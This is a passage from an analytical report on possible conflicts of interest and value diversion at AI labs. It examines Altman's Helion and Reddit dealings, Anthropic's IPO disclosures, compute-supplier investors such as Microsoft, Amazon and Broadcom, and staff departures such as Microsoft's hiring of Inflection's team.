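An outsider could check deals with some of these companies more easily than with others. Several firms process card payments, so OpenAI could ask Stripe's competitors for quotes. No comparable market exists for research partnerships with a company trying to slow aging, or for electricity from a kind of power plant that nobody has yet made work commercially.

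Brockman, OpenAI's president, has financial ties to Altman as well as to OpenAI. The House Oversight Committee is investigating possible conflicts of interest, and its letter to Altman (2026) cites trial disclosures that Brockman held stakes in two start-ups backed by Altman and a percentage of Altman's family fund. *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* (Mathur, 2026) lists both men as backers of Helion.

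Unlike Altman, Brockman owns a large stake in OpenAI, worth nearly $30 billion according to a Reuters report cited in the committee's letter. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* puts the company's valuation at roughly $850 billion, so he would own about 3.5% of it. By the formula above, he would profit from an overpayment to Helion only if he owned more than 3.5% of Helion, including any shares held through Altman's fund. His OpenAI stake therefore gives him some reason to protect the company in such a deal. His share of the family fund creates a different problem, because it gives him an interest in how well Altman's investments do generally.

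### The Helion proposal

OpenAI and Helion signed an agreement in 2024 that gave OpenAI a chance to buy power. Altman testified that OpenAI had never bought or received any. He knew of a second agreement, from March 2026, but said he was not familiar with its details. Helion's first commercial plant is still under construction, and the company has agreed to sell its power to Microsoft from 2028.

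Altman also proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion, more than six times its earlier valuation, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that the House Oversight Committee quotes. OpenAI did not make the investment. Wallstreetcn attributes this to strong internal objections.

The proposal is still a useful example because its reported terms are specific enough to work out who would have gained. Investors had valued Helion at $5.4 billion in January 2025. Suppose that this was its true worth, that Altman owned exactly a third, and that the $35 billion valuation included OpenAI's money.

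For $500 million, OpenAI would have received 0.5/35 of Helion, or about 1.43%. Including the new cash, Helion would have been worth $5.9 billion, and OpenAI's shares about $84 million. OpenAI would have lost the other $416 million to Helion's existing shareholders, and Altman's third of that gain would have been about $139 million.

The paper value of his stake would have risen far more, from $1.8 billion (a third of a $5.4 billion company) to $11.5 billion after the deal (a slightly smaller percentage of a company valued at $35 billion). Almost all of that $9.7 billion increase would have come from applying OpenAI's price to shares that OpenAI was not buying.

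Mathur reports that Helion raised $465 million from other investors in June 2026, at a valuation of $15.5 billion including the new money. The table repeats the calculation with that valuation, first as Helion's true worth and then as the price OpenAI might have paid. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and Altman's stake before the deal is always a third.

| Valuation at which OpenAI invests | Helion's true worth beforehand | OpenAI's loss | Altman's real gain | Rise in paper value of Altman's stake |
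|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 5.4 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 9.7 |
| 35 | 15.5 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 6.3 |
| 15.5 | 5.4 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 3.2 |

The second row is probably closer to the truth than the first, because the June price was newer and Helion had made technical progress in the meantime. Helion had announced that its test machine had used fusion fuel and reached temperatures above 150 million degrees Celsius. Using the second row's numbers, OpenAI would still have lost more than half of what it put in.

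However, the June price is not a fully independent check. Thrive Capital, which led the round, is also a major investor in OpenAI. Altman had also left Helion's board by then so that Helion and OpenAI could explore working together "at significant scale". The June investors may therefore have been paying partly for business they expected OpenAI to bring. If so, using their price to judge whether OpenAI was offering too much is somewhat circular. By September the round had grown to $500 million, despite doubts about whether Helion would meet its schedule for Microsoft (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*).

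The calculation could overstate OpenAI's loss. Investors in start-ups often receive preferred shares, which let them recover their money before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold at a low price. Those shares are worth more than an equal stake in ordinary shares, especially when the company may fail. OpenAI might also have obtained other benefits, such as an early claim on Helion's electricity. In the first row, a benefit worth $416 million would have let OpenAI break even.

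Whether a claim on fusion power could be worth that much depends largely on engineering, and no company has yet shown that fusion can produce power commercially. Wallstreetcn reports that Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director with close ties to Musk, criticized the 2024 agreement in court because the technology was so speculative. A company that needs enormous amounts of electricity could still reasonably bet on an unproven source of it, and the price could be fair even if the bet is unlikely to succeed.

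Altman's exact share of Helion matters less. His disclosed stake of $1.65 billion was about 31% of the company rather than a third, and using 31% reduces his real gain in the first row to about $127 million.

A loss of $416 million would be about 0.05% of OpenAI's value at an $850 billion valuation, far too little to show up in a share price. But with the 26% stake it held after the recapitalization, the OpenAI Foundation's share of the loss would have been about $108 million, which is a lot for a charity to lose on one deal.

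The paper gain would matter too, because an insider can turn some of it into cash. Someone who sold a tenth of Altman's stake at the $35 billion valuation would receive about $1.15 billion for shares really worth $0.19 billion, a profit of roughly $0.96 billion. That is nearly seven times the real gain from OpenAI's overpayment. The buyers of those shares, not OpenAI, would bear the loss, so an investigator who looked only at OpenAI's accounts would miss it.

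This is also why a lab can be useful to an insider without investing anything. Wallstreetcn reports that after the June round Altman's stake in Helion was worth at least $4.1 billion. It had gained about $2.5 billion since late 2025, although OpenAI had not put in the $500 million. It is impossible to tell from the valuation alone how much of the gain came from Helion's technology and how much from its connection to OpenAI.

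### What recusal covered

OpenAI's main defense is that Altman did not decide these matters. He testified that he had consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. When Musk's lawyer asked what that meant in reality, Altman said his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms".

Those are the most important steps, but the answer leaves out much of what happens before them. An executive can suggest the company, introduce the two sides, choose the staff who will negotiate, and persuade colleagues that the lab urgently needs what the company sells. Altman acknowledged that he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, and that he did so while chairing Helion's board. His account is therefore compatible with the report that he proposed the $500 million investment, since he could have proposed it and left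 the decision to others.

Recusal also works less well when the people who take over depend on the person who has stepped aside. Employees who evaluate a deal with the chief executive's other company know about his interest in it, and they will still work for him afterwards. Handing the Helion decision to Brockman would not have helped much either, because he also backed Helion. The obvious alternative is to leave the decision to directors who have no stake in the outside company and whose careers do not depend on Altman.

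According to reporting quoted by the House Oversight Committee, the Helion proposal "unnerved" some OpenAI employees, who stayed out of a Slack channel set up to discuss it because they worried that their messages might end up in court. This could mean that OpenAI's culture worked, since people recognized a conflict and the deal did not happen. But when employees are afraid to write down their objections, the board has less information and any later investigator has fewer written records. The reports are secondhand, and it is unclear from them how many employees felt this way.

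Altman left Helion's board in March 2026. A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that he left so the companies could explore future partnerships. Leaving removed one conflict, his legal duty as a director to act in Helion's interests, but he kept his shares and therefore his financial interest in the company.

### What the board knew

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, defended Altman at the trial. PYMNTS, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Taylor called him "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his ties to other companies. Taylor also emphasized that Altman had recused himself from the Helion discussions.

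According to reporting cited in the House Oversight Committee's letter, the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 were troubled by how little they knew about his investments and felt they could not tell how he might benefit from deals he pursued for OpenAI. Their account differs from Taylor's, but both may be accurate, because Taylor became chairman when Altman returned and was describing a later period. Altman may have begun to disclose more after being dismissed partly over this issue.

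Taylor's testimony deserves some weight because he had direct knowledge and was under oath. But he chaired a company that was a defendant in the case, and he was speaking about the chief executive his board had chosen to keep. Even if Altman disclosed everything, the board would only have learned that it needed to check the price. His disclosure would not show whether anyone did so, or whether the directors compared Helion with other sources of electricity.

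The new board created an audit committee to review conflicts of interest involving directors and officers, including Altman. The congressional letter objects that OpenAI disclosed no details about the committee. A record of how many deals the committee had examined, rejected or repriced would be much better evidence than opinions of Altman's candor.

### The Reddit deal

Altman explained the Reddit deal differently because he did take part in it. He said the agreement came out of mediation under the threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to be involved because he knew the most about it.

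This reasonably answers the suggestion that he used OpenAI to seek business for a company he partly owned. If Reddit was threatening to sue, OpenAI had to deal with Reddit rather than another company. The board's request also indicates that the directors knew he was involved, and someone who knows the background to a dispute may well get a better settlement.

It does not show whether $200 million was a fair price. A legal settlement is particularly hard to check because its value depends on how likely OpenAI was to lose in court and how much losing would have cost. A negotiator with shares in the other side also has a weaker reason to push the price down. If someone owned 5% of a company like Reddit and none of the lab, each extra $10 million the lab paid would be worth $500,000 to them. The board could have had Altman brief another negotiator or asked an independent lawyer to estimate what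 the claim was worth. Either would have used what he knew with less risk that his shares would affect the outcome.

The court never ruled on whether Altman's deals were fair to OpenAI, because Musk's case was filed too late. The public evidence shows that Altman had large conflicts of interest and took part in at least one negotiation where he had a conflict, but it doesn't show that OpenAI overpaid anyone.

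### What Anthropic reports about its leaders

Anthropic's stock market filing contains information that OpenAI has not yet had to publish. Outsiders know about the investments of OpenAI's leaders mainly from a hostile lawsuit and from journalists.

The most obvious difference is that Anthropic's leaders own a lot of Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, found that the filing lists a nearly identical stake of about 240 million shares for each of the seven co-founders. If Anthropic overpaid a company that one of them partly owned, all seven would bear some of the loss. The other six, who might have no stake in the supplier, would have a financial reason to object. At OpenAI, Brockman's stake could have a similar effect, but the chief executive has no such stake.

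The founders' shares in Anthropic don't guarantee that they will avoid a bad deal. A founder who owned a few percent of Anthropic and a third of a supplier would still gain much more than they lost if Anthropic overpaid the supplier. The founders have also promised to give away most of their wealth, which could weaken the deterrent if they come to care less about money that is going to charity, or strengthen it if they think the charities will do a great deal of good with it.

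*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 33 exhibits that came with the filing. Several concern the company's dealings with its own leaders and staff, namely directors' pay, severance, equity plans and indemnification, which is a promise to cover directors' and officers' legal costs and liabilities from their work. All of these transfer value from the company to insiders, and nearly every large company has similar arrangements. They would become tunneling only if the amounts were well above what the company needed to pay to get and keep good people.

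Another exhibit covers donation matching, in which a company adds its own contribution to gifts that other people make. Matching can direct a company's resources to causes chosen by insiders without making them richer. An ordinary shareholder would still see this as a loss to the company, but for a lab with a public mission, the money could be well spent or could fund an insider's pet project, depending on which charities qualify.

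The most unusual arrangements are two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder, vote shares held by two charities. The charities keep the financial value of the shares, so the proxies do not divert money to Amodei, but they do widen the gap between his voting power and his financial stake.

None of the contracts Rijo describes is a purchase from a business identified as belonging to an Anthropic director or officer, unlike the deals with Helion and Reddit. But exhibits are not a complete list of related-party transactions, because companies attach their important contracts and describe other dealings with insiders in the prospectus itself. The exhibits therefore cannot rule out a smaller deal, or one that Anthropic signs after its listing.

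Having disinterested trustees elect most of Anthropic's board doesn't fully solve the problem either. A trustee with no stake in Anthropic could still own shares in one of its suppliers, which would put them in the same position as Altman in the formula. The danger is smaller because the trustees don't negotiate supply contracts. But to prevent this kind of conflict, a rule meant to keep them from caring about Anthropic's profits would also have to cover their other investments.

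## Deals with investors that also supply computing power

AI models need huge numbers of specialized chips, and some of the companies that supply these chips are also the labs' largest investors. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and rents computing power to it, and Amazon and Google do the same with Anthropic. A supplier that invests in a lab keeps the full amount of any overpayment by the lab, whereas a founder who owns part of a supplier gets only a fraction.

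### How an owner gains by overcharging

A supplier that owns 20% of a lab gains 80 cents before tax for every dollar it charges the lab above the fair price. It receives the extra dollar, but the lab is worth a dollar less, so the supplier's shares lose 20 cents. The lab's other owners lose 80 cents. If a $10 billion contract were overpriced by $500 million, the supplier would gain $400 million before tax.

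When a supplier overcharges a lab it partly owns, its own stake loses some value, so overcharging is a little less attractive to it than to an unrelated supplier. But the investment may also make overcharging easier, because a large investor may know how much the lab can afford, have friends among its executives, or have invested on the condition that the lab buys from it.

An exclusivity condition forbids the lab to buy computing power elsewhere, which removes the competing offers that would expose a high price. A minimum purchase commitment can have a similar effect. Suppose a lab has promised to spend $10 billion with one supplier and has used only $8 billion of computing power. A competitor offers to do the remaining work for $1.5 billion instead of $2 billion. The lab should refuse, because it owes the first supplier the remaining $2 billion anyway.

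A revenue share gives the supplier a percentage of the lab's sales, even when those sales are unprofitable. Take a supplier that receives 20% of revenue and owns 27% of the lab, as Microsoft did at OpenAI under the 2025 terms. If the lab sells $100 of services that cost $90 to provide, it makes $10 before paying the revenue share and loses $10 afterwards. The supplier collects $20, while its share of the loss is $2.70. It may therefore want the lab to grow even when growth makes the other owners poorer.

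Loans make prices harder to judge, because a supplier that is also a lender can charge too little for the computing power and too much for the loan, or the reverse. Payment in shares raises a different problem, because the shares must be valued. Wallstreetcn reports that OpenAI paid for $488 million of computing power with its own stock in the first quarter of 2026. If the stock was worth 20% more than that, the sellers received about $98 million too much. This would be equity tunneling if the sellers were insiders. OpenAI has no daily share price to check the valuation against.

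### What OpenAI pays Microsoft

In June 2026, a leak from OpenAI's confidential IPO filing showed that related parties such as Microsoft received about 72% of the company's cost of revenue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look* (2026). Cost of revenue is what a company spends directly on providing what it sells, which for OpenAI is largely the computing power that runs ChatGPT and its other products. Wallstreetcn reports that related parties received about 45% of OpenAI's total spending in the first quarter. Both outlets cite The Information, whose original report appears to be *OpenAI’s Light Balance Sheet Could Face a Hard Look Before IPO*.

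The percentages can be turned into rough dollar amounts. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* gives a gross margin of 39% and an operating loss of $9.3 billion. Cost of revenue was therefore about $3.5 billion, of which related parties received about $2.5 billion. Total spending was about $15 billion, and their 45% came to nearly $7 billion. (Wallstreetcn describes the $3.5 billion as the amount paid to related parties, but it seems to be the whole cost of revenue.)

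Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, including $10.6 billion for research and development and $6 billion for cost of revenue. That was about half of the $34 billion OpenAI spent that year (Stan, 2026). Most of this money went to Microsoft as a supplier, which is not in itself evidence of unfair terms. Some of it was probably revenue share rather than payment for computing, since a 20% share of OpenAI's $13 billion in revenue would have been $2.6 billion.

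The 72% figure measures how much OpenAI depends on related parties, but it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI overpays them. If those parties had charged half as much for the same computing power, they would still have received about 56% of OpenAI's cost of revenue.

When a lab depends on an investor for computing power, even a small percentage overcharge is expensive. Nobody has shown that Microsoft overcharged OpenAI, but if Microsoft received all of the $2.5 billion and a tenth of it was an overcharge, then under the ownership stakes from the 2025 recapitalization, Microsoft would have gained about $183 million in three months and the OpenAI Foundation would have lost $65 million.

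Related parties also buy from OpenAI. Wallstreetcn puts their purchases at $758 million in the first quarter, twelve times as much as a year earlier and about 13% of OpenAI's revenue. An investor could make such purchases to help a lab through a difficult period, to make its sales look stronger before an IPO, or simply because it wants the product.

PitchBook (2026) reports that a renegotiation in April 2026 capped Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at $38 billion, and estimates that this will save OpenAI between $70 billion and $97 billion through 2030. At the 2025 rate of 20%, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue. Microsoft would receive no share of revenue beyond that, so its interests would be closer to those of the other shareholders. The companies have not disclosed the terms after 2030.

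The new cap suggests that OpenAI had some bargaining power. OpenAI may have given Microsoft something valuable in return, so the estimated saving does not measure any earlier overcharging.

### Anthropic's suppliers

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum commitments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the computing power. If the three companies overcharged by 5%, the minimums alone would cost Anthropic an extra $13.8 billion, more than 30 times OpenAI's largest loss in the Helion calculation.

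Anthropic would also find it difficult to leave these agreements. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic can end any of the three only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. Anthropic can also cancel parts of the Microsoft agreement if Microsoft never delivers the capacity.

The table compares the three suppliers with the largest known financing arrangements.

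| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Financing offered | Ownership after the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Up to $20 billion, half of it used at the listing | 13.4% |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Up to $15 billion | 14.6% |
| Broadcom | $125.2 billion over five years | Up to $42 billion in notes | About $1 billion of shares bought at the listing |

In the most unusual of these deals, the chip maker Broadcom leases computing capacity to Anthropic and would also lend it part of the money for the lease. The capacity is based on tensor processing units, AI chips that Broadcom develops with Google. KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story, reports that the loan could cover about a third of the lease's cost. Anthropic would borrow by issuing notes (promises to repay) that could later convert into Anthropic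 shares.

Rijo found that Anthropic can use the notes only to pay the lease fees, not to raise cash. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". Interest compounds quarterly, so a billion dollars borrowed would grow in five years to about $1.56 billion at 9%, or $1.9 billion at 13%.

It is hard to tell whether 9% is too much. Lenders usually accept less interest when they can convert a loan into shares, so the answer depends partly on the conversion terms. It also depends on the rent, because a reasonable interest rate would not help Anthropic much if the chips were overpriced. Anthropic does not have to borrow the money, and it said it did not expect to issue any notes before its IPO.

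Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that Broadcom's roles as supplier and financier create "potential conflicts of interest". Anthropic has put cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit. Certain defaults could make much of the rent due immediately while limiting Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it, so this credit might be least useful when Anthropic was in the most trouble.

Other suppliers tie their funding to milestones. Google's funding depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months and on conditions in some of Anthropic's computing agreements with other companies. Amazon's becomes available in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. The chip maker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as AMD's chips arrived and went into use. If AMD paid more than the stock was worth, it would in effect be discounting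 the chips, and if it paid less, Anthropic's other shareholders would bear part of the chips' cost.

The revenue targets could affect Anthropic's mission as well as its finances. If Anthropic delayed a model for safety reasons and its sales fell below a target, Google could postpone the funding tied to that target, while Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments. Anthropic says it has exceeded these targets in the past, so the pressure may be slight now.

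Amazon's older loans to Anthropic show how a supplier could use a generous loan to hide overcharging for computing power. Before the listing, Anthropic owed Amazon $6.2 billion in interest-free loans. At Broadcom's 9% rate, the interest would have been about $560 million a year. Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon averages roughly $11 billion a year, so Amazon could recover the missing interest by overcharging by about 5%. Someone who examined only the loans would then think that Amazon was subsidizing Anthropic.

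Amazon could also collect these loans by withholding money that it owed Anthropic under their commercial agreements. If Anthropic ran short of cash, this would help Amazon recover its money before other creditors. At least some of the loans turned into shares when Anthropic went public.

### The share purchases at the listing

Anthropic (2026) announced that seven companies had bought about $26 billion of its shares alongside the public offering: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip maker TSMC. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Google bought about $10 billion of shares and AMD $2.5 billion. Both purchases counted toward funding the two companies had already promised, so Anthropic received that money sooner but did not receive more in total.

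All seven companies paid $83 a share, the same price as investors in the public offering, which makes the share sale much easier to judge than the chip contracts. However, a guaranteed allocation can itself be a benefit when a stock is in demand. The shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, the day the seven completed their purchases, giving them a combined paper gain of about $1.9 billion.

These purchases gave the suppliers no say in ordinary shareholder votes, because the shares are nonvoting. Amazon's 14.6% stake is above the 12% limit in its agreement with Anthropic, but Amazon can waive that limit. Given their stakes after the listing, Amazon would keep about 85 cents of each dollar it overcharged Anthropic, and Google about 87 cents. If either has the power to overcharge, that power probably comes from the contracts and from Anthropic's need for chips.

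### Captive buyers or labs that needed help

The main argument that the labs are captive buyers is that they would find it hard to switch suppliers. Anthropic has promised to spend very large sums over many years, and its suppliers also help it find customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that cloud marketplaces, the online stores where cloud companies sell other firms' software, brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A supplier could take value through its commission on those sales as well as through the price of computing. A lab might also accept a high price for computing because it fears losing the customers its supplier brings in.

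Anthropic buys computing power from several competing companies. It has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on capacity from SpaceXAI, which was not among the companies that bought shares at the listing. OpenAI gets computing power from Oracle and Amazon as well as Microsoft. A lab with this many suppliers can threaten to place its next order elsewhere, even if it cannot escape its existing contracts.

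The opposite view is that the suppliers were propping up the labs. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure. OpenAI lost about $38.5 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts seen by Zitron (*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, 2026). Few banks would want to lend to companies like these, but a chip supplier has an extra reason to lend because it wants their future orders.

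A supplier can also take more risk than a bank. Suppose a lab buys chips on credit for $100, and they cost the seller $40 to make. If the lab repays only $50, the seller still makes $10, whereas a bank that had lent the lab $100 would lose $50. Such lending could keep a promising lab in business. But it works better when the chips are priced well above cost, which makes it difficult to separate the cost of credit from an overcharge.

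Anthropic no longer seems to need much financial support from its computing suppliers. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion, of which only $15 billion came from large cloud companies, which had already committed the money, according to Anthropic. It then received about $91.6 billion from its public offering. The suppliers may still have helped indirectly, because their promises of computing power could have made outside investors more willing to buy. Even so, Anthropic could probably have found money elsewhere in 2026.

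The suppliers' motives could also be mostly commercial. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research quoted by Reuters, thought Broadcom was having to follow Nvidia in using its balance sheet to sell chips. On that view, Broadcom was offering credit to win an order, as sellers of expensive equipment often do, rather than rescuing or exploiting Anthropic.

The early investments look more like attempts to prop up the labs than the 2026 deals do, but there is no proof that investors overcharged the labs in either case. Support at one stage could also lead to overcharging later, because a lab that was desperate for money in 2024 might have accepted terms that still made it overpay in 2030.

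### The missing price comparisons

Competing bids would be the most direct evidence of whether an investor overcharged a lab for computing power. If the lab turned down a cheaper offer of similar computing power in favor of the investor's, it would need a good reason, such as faster delivery or better chips. If the investor made the best offer, overcharging would be much less likely. But losing bids are rarely public, and an exclusivity clause can prevent rival bids altogether.

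Prices charged to unrelated customers would also help show whether a lab is paying a fair price. If Amazon charged Anthropic 10% more than it charged an unrelated company for the same amount of computing on similar terms, that would suggest overcharging. A lower price would suggest a subsidy, or just a discount for a very large order. If everyone paid the same high price, a chip shortage would be a more likely cause than Amazon's stake in Anthropic.

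SpaceX's prospectus lists a deal with Anthropic at $1.25 billion a month for capacity at two groups of data centers, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors. In June 2026, The Information reported that SpaceX would lease capacity to another AI company, Reflection, for $150 million a month. Anthropic's bill is more than eight times as large, but comparing the prices would require knowing the number and type of chips each company gets.

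A fair price also depends on the length of the commitment. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon runs until 2036, whereas either side can cancel Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX with 90 days' notice after an initial period. A supplier should normally give a discount for ten years of guaranteed business, so if Amazon and SpaceX charged Anthropic the same price for equivalent computing power, Amazon's deal could be the worse one.

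Outsiders cannot make these comparisons for the largest contracts. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Google's and Amazon's deals with Anthropic appear in the suppliers' filings only as part of larger totals. Anthropic's public copies of its contracts omit chip prices and several conversion prices, and OpenAI's filing is still confidential. Even an investigator who knew every price would have to value the chips, loans and shares together, because a supplier could lose money on one and make it back on another.

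## Moving staff, technology and business opportunities out of a lab

Comparing prices helps only when a lab buys or sells something. A lab also loses value if its researchers leave together for another company, or if its chief executive hears a promising business idea and pursues it elsewhere. Neither requires a contract between the lab and an insider, so the rules on related-party transactions may never apply.

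### Why a lab's assets can leave

AI labs rent much of their computing power, and many of their other valuable assets are files or things their staff know. Employees can resign whenever they like. Courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, do not enforce most agreements that bar former employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law forbids researchers to take confidential code to a new employer, but it is much harder to stop them from using what they remember about which expensive experiments failed.

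A lab has firmer legal rights over its model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training. But it can still license them to another company while keeping its own copy. Suppose the lab accepts $100 million for a license that would fetch $500 million on the open market. Its accounts will show $100 million of income rather than a loss of $400 million. The deal is a related-party transaction if an insider owns the company that gets the license, but it may not be if the insider's only tie to that company is a recent job offer.

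Weights also go out of date without the people who made them. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a lab that made a chatbot called Pi. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the move in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) and concluded that existing intellectual property was unlikely to stay competitive unless an expert team kept developing the products. A lab could therefore keep legal title to everything it owned and still lose most of its value.

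### Diversion without self-dealing

Most safeguards against tunneling target self-dealing, in which a company does business with the person who controls it or with another of that person's companies. Bebchuk and Hamdani, in *The Agency Costs of Controlling Shareholders*, argue that even if these safeguards are strictly enforced, someone who controls several businesses can move value from one to another without any transaction between them.

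An insider can divert value from a lab by trading favors with an outsider. A bank might give a lab's founder a cheap personal loan because it hopes to manage the lab's IPO. If the founder then helps the bank win that work at an inflated fee, the lab has in effect paid for the founder's loan. Bebchuk and Hamdani give a real example from Israel, where IDB Holdings raised $83 million in 2012 despite doubts that it could pay its debts. Underwriters who bought shares later testified that the offering was unattractive, but that they hoped for work from other companies in the IDB group.

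A controller can also decide which company gets a new opportunity. Suppose a founder owns 20% of a lab and 50% of a private start-up, and someone offers the founder a business that would be worth $200 million to the lab or $100 million to the start-up. The founder's share would be $40 million if the lab took it and $50 million if the start-up did, so the founder gains by choosing the start-up, even though the business would be worth half as much there.

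Bebchuk and Hamdani acknowledge that there is no direct evidence of how common this kind of diversion is. Their argument is strongest in explaining why diversion would be so hard to prohibit. Independent directors would have to examine ordinary business decisions, such as the choice of supplier, and guess at the motives behind them. If they did this thoroughly, they would more or less be running the company.

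### The duty not to take opportunities

The law does limit when insiders can take a lab's business opportunities. In Delaware, directors and officers may not take one for themselves if the company could afford it, it falls within the company's line of business, the company has an interest or reasonable expectation in it, and taking it would conflict with their duties. If they offer it to the board first and the board turns it down, they are generally free to pursue it.

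This duty works reasonably well for a director with one outside business, but less well for someone who controls several related companies, since more than one of them may have a good claim to the same idea. Delaware courts have also left it unclear whether the duty binds controlling shareholders when they act as shareholders. In the *Digex* case in 2000, a judge rejected a claim that a controlling shareholder had taken the company's opportunity by steering a buyer toward a deal with the shareholder itself.

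A Korean case shows that a court may hold an insider liable for unfair prices but not for taking a business opportunity. The chairman of Hyundai Motor and his son owned a private company that carried freight for the group. According to Bebchuk and Hamdani, the court held the chairman liable for unfairly raising the freight charges, but it did not find that he had taken an opportunity belonging to Hyundai, which might have run the freight business itself.

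The Delaware test would be even harder to apply to AI labs. A company trying to build general-purpose AI could claim that almost any software idea is in its line of business, but its directors couldn't realistically review every start-up that an executive wanted to back. It would also be hard to judge whether the lab had the resources to pursue an opportunity itself. Labs are nearly always short of computing power, so an executive could often argue that the lab had no capacity to spare.

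Elon Musk runs both Tesla and SpaceX, which have two joint projects, a planned chip factory called Terafab and an AI software venture called Macrohard. Electrek (2026) found in SpaceX's stock market filing that the companies had not settled the financial terms or the intellectual property rights for either. If Macrohard succeeds, Musk will have a great deal of influence over which company's shareholders benefit.

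### Microsoft and Inflection

Inflection was a public benefit corporation. Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded it in 2022, and its stated objective was to create "a personal AI for everyone". In March 2024 Microsoft hired nearly all of Inflection's staff, including Suleyman and Simonyan, but did not buy the company.

Microsoft paid Inflection for a non-exclusive license to its technology and for a waiver in which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the hiring. The CMA removed the amounts from its published decision, but MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* puts the whole deal at $650 million. Greenberg, a writer for the technology site Digit, reports that Inflection used the cash to reimburse its investors, who included Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt.

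Microsoft was already an insider of sorts because it had invested in Inflection and lent it money. Hoffman also sat on Microsoft's board. These ties gave some of the people involved a conflict of interest, but they do not show that anyone set unfair terms.

This kind of deal can shift money from a lab's shareholders to its staff even when the buyer is a stranger. Suppose a buyer will spend $1 billion in total and the founder owns 10% of the lab. In an ordinary purchase, the founder would receive $100 million and the other shareholders $900 million. Suppose instead that the buyer pays $600 million for a license and $400 million in extra compensation to the staff, including $150 million to the founder. If the lab passes the license fee on to its shareholders, the founder gets $210 million and the other shareholders get $540 million. The buyer spends the same amount either way, so it has little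 reason to object.

Nobody outside the deal can tell whether this happened at Inflection, because the CMA also redacted the value of the job offers. An investigator would need to compare the offers with what Microsoft paid similar researchers from other companies. Higher pay for the Inflection staff might be a disguised part of the purchase price, or a fair premium for a team that already worked well together.

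Inflection kept its brand, its chatbot Pi and ownership of its technology. A new chief executive turned the company toward selling AI to other businesses, and in August 2024 it announced a limit on how much free users could talk to Pi. Suleyman's team continued developing consumer AI at Microsoft, which is not a public benefit corporation. The people who had been pursuing Inflection's stated objective no longer worked for the company that was legally committed to a public benefit.

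Microsoft told the CMA that this was ordinary hiring. It said that employees had decided individually whether to resign, no minimum number had to accept, and Inflection could still license its technology to anyone. The regulator disagreed and treated the deal as a merger, because it found that Microsoft had gained a team with shared projects and know-how that it could not have assembled by hiring people separately. It cleared the merger because Pi was not a significant competitor.

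That decision helps establish what Microsoft acquired, but a competition regulator has no reason to ask whether the price was fair or the mission survived. Inflection may not have had much of a future. The CMA found that the company had failed to increase its user numbers and would have struggled to win customers from competitors. Investors probably recovered more than they would have from a slow decline. The public received no payment for the change of plan, and nobody needed a waiver from it because it had no legal claim.

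### The threat to leave OpenAI

Four months earlier, Microsoft had come close to hiring the staff of a much larger lab. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft announced that he and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there would be jobs for everyone.

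The threat was credible partly because Microsoft already had the computers to run OpenAI's technology and extensive rights to use it. The nonprofit's directors still had voting control, but the company might soon have had almost no employees, and Altman was back within days.

The staff had a financial motive. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been planning to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed if the crisis had continued. But many employees may also have thought the board was making a mistake, and they knew more about the lab than most outsiders did. Signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs, so it is hard to know how many would have left.

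No staff or technology moved in the end, so this was not tunneling. The threat was still a serious problem for the nonprofit, because anyone with enough support among the employees could use it against a future board. A ban on paying out profits does not prevent such a threat, since people can leave a nonprofit without taking any of its money. A lab could ask its investors to promise not to hire its staff, but this would deprive employees of outside offers and could break antitrust law.

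### xAI's mergers with X and SpaceX

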